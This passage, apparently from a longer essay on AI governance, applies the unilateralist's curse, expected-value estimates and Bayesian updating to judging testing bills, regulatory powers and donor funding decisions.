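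This suggests improving the measure until it beats doing nothing across the whole range. For instance, a law could require testers to check whether competing models have the same flaw before officials act on it. That comparison would have helped with Fable. If the requirement kept the increase in false alarms to at most 10 points, the worst result would be 10 − 9 = +1, and refusing to pay would no longer be acceptable.

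Greaves also warns against paralysis. People choose careers and have children without being able to weigh all the consequences, and someone who could never decide because of this would seem unwell. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks. Even if that is right, it gives no special reason to leave governments as they are, because the consequences of doing nothing are just as hard to foresee.

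### The unilateralist's curse

A donor who concludes that a project is worthwhile should ask why nobody else has funded it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, at least one of them will take it more often than is best. Suppose the true value of a project is −1, and the donors' estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A single donor has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the project worthwhile. With four donors, the chance that at least one does is about half.

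The same thing happens in reverse when any one party can block an action. If four agencies must each approve a model whose true value is +1, there is about an even chance that at least one of them wrongly objects. The Commerce Secretary created this risk when he wanted every relevant part of the government to approve GPT-5.6. The risk would be lower if one agency were responsible for the decision and the others advised it.

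Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, defer to the group, or require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, a person should act only if their estimate of the action's value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when two people could act, and at least one standard deviation above zero when four could.

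The advice matters most for actions that one person can take and nobody can undo, such as publishing a way around a model's safeguards or telling a minister that AI could win wars. It matters less for hiring a tester, since the employer can end the contract. Acts of Congress need so many people's agreement that the greater danger is someone wrongly blocking them. Conformity can also do harm, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone usually does good. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is a good example. A donor should therefore find out why others declined, since their refusal is a reason to hold back if they knew of a problem but not if they merely had nothing to gain.

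### How to judge a proposal

It is better to judge a specific proposal than AI governance as a whole. Suppose a bill would give the American testing center twenty more engineers and let the Commerce Secretary hold back any model until the center has tested it. Someone assessing the bill should write down a range for each quantity in the formula and note which guesses would change the sign.

They should also assess the capacity the bill adds (the engineers) separately from the authority it grants (the power to hold models back). With *p*, *L* and *C* as before and *M* at 1,000, suppose the engineers raise the chance of catching a danger by 2 points, lower the chance of a false alarm by 1 point, and raise the chance of misuse by 0.1 points. Their net value is 2 + 0.9 − 1 = +1.9. Suppose the power to hold models back raises the chance of catching a danger by a further 6 points, but also raises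 the chance of a false alarm by 8 points and of misuse by 1 point. Its net value is 6 − 7.2 − 10 = −11.2. The bill as a whole looks bad, although the engineers are worth having. The two parts do affect each other, because engineers may achieve little if nobody can act on their findings, and a secretary without engineers would use the power more clumsily.

To estimate the risk of misuse, it helps to imagine the bill being carried out by the politician one trusts least. As secretary, that politician could order tests of one company's model and delay it indefinitely. But only the danger the bill adds counts, so one should also ask what the same secretary could do without it. In 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used an old export rule to take Anthropic's models off the market. New engineers might make such uses of old powers look more respectable, or they might write a report that makes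 them embarrassing.

The answers may suggest a better bill. Suppose Congress makes the secretary release the model after 30 days, publish reasons for any delay, and ask for the power again after three years. The power might then catch only 5 points of dangers, but add 3 points of false alarms and 0.2 points of misuse. It would be worth 5 − 2.7 − 2 = +0.3, which is too close to zero to trust the sign but much better than −11.2.

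An expiry date is useful because legislators rarely get around to repealing old laws. But reversibility also lets a hostile successor undo the safeguards, so Congress should make the duty to publish reasons harder to remove than the power it restrains. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay can mean missing the moment when action would have worked. A temporary power may therefore be worth adopting in time even if it isn't perfectly reversible.

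Publication lets outsiders notice abuse, but some results should stay secret. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) warns that methods for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities could help people misuse it, and that sharing them more widely makes leaks more likely. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel for warnings can also make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning. A sensible compromise is to publish rules and reasons, and to keep the details of an attack confidential at least until defenders are ready.

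Anyone who takes a side should write down in advance what would change their mind. The best test is an event that one side considers more likely than the other does. Someone who thinks testers restrain officials might see a 60 per cent chance that officials will, within two years, release a model they had meant to block because of a good test result. Someone who thinks testers encourage coercion might put the chance at 20 per cent. If it happens, a person who initially thought the two views equally likely should become 75 per cent confident in the first, because 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If it doesn't, their confidence in the first view should fall to about 33 per cent.

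Donors can also pay for evidence of this kind, such as a comparison of congressional offices with and without Horizon fellows. Good's theorem applies directly, because the donor both learns the result and makes the decision. Suppose a programme is equally likely to be worth +14.5 or −3.5. Funding it without a study is worth 5.5 on average. A donor who knew which it was, and funded it only if it did good, would get 7.25 on average. A perfectly reliable study would therefore be worth up to 1.75, nearly a third of the programme's expected value.
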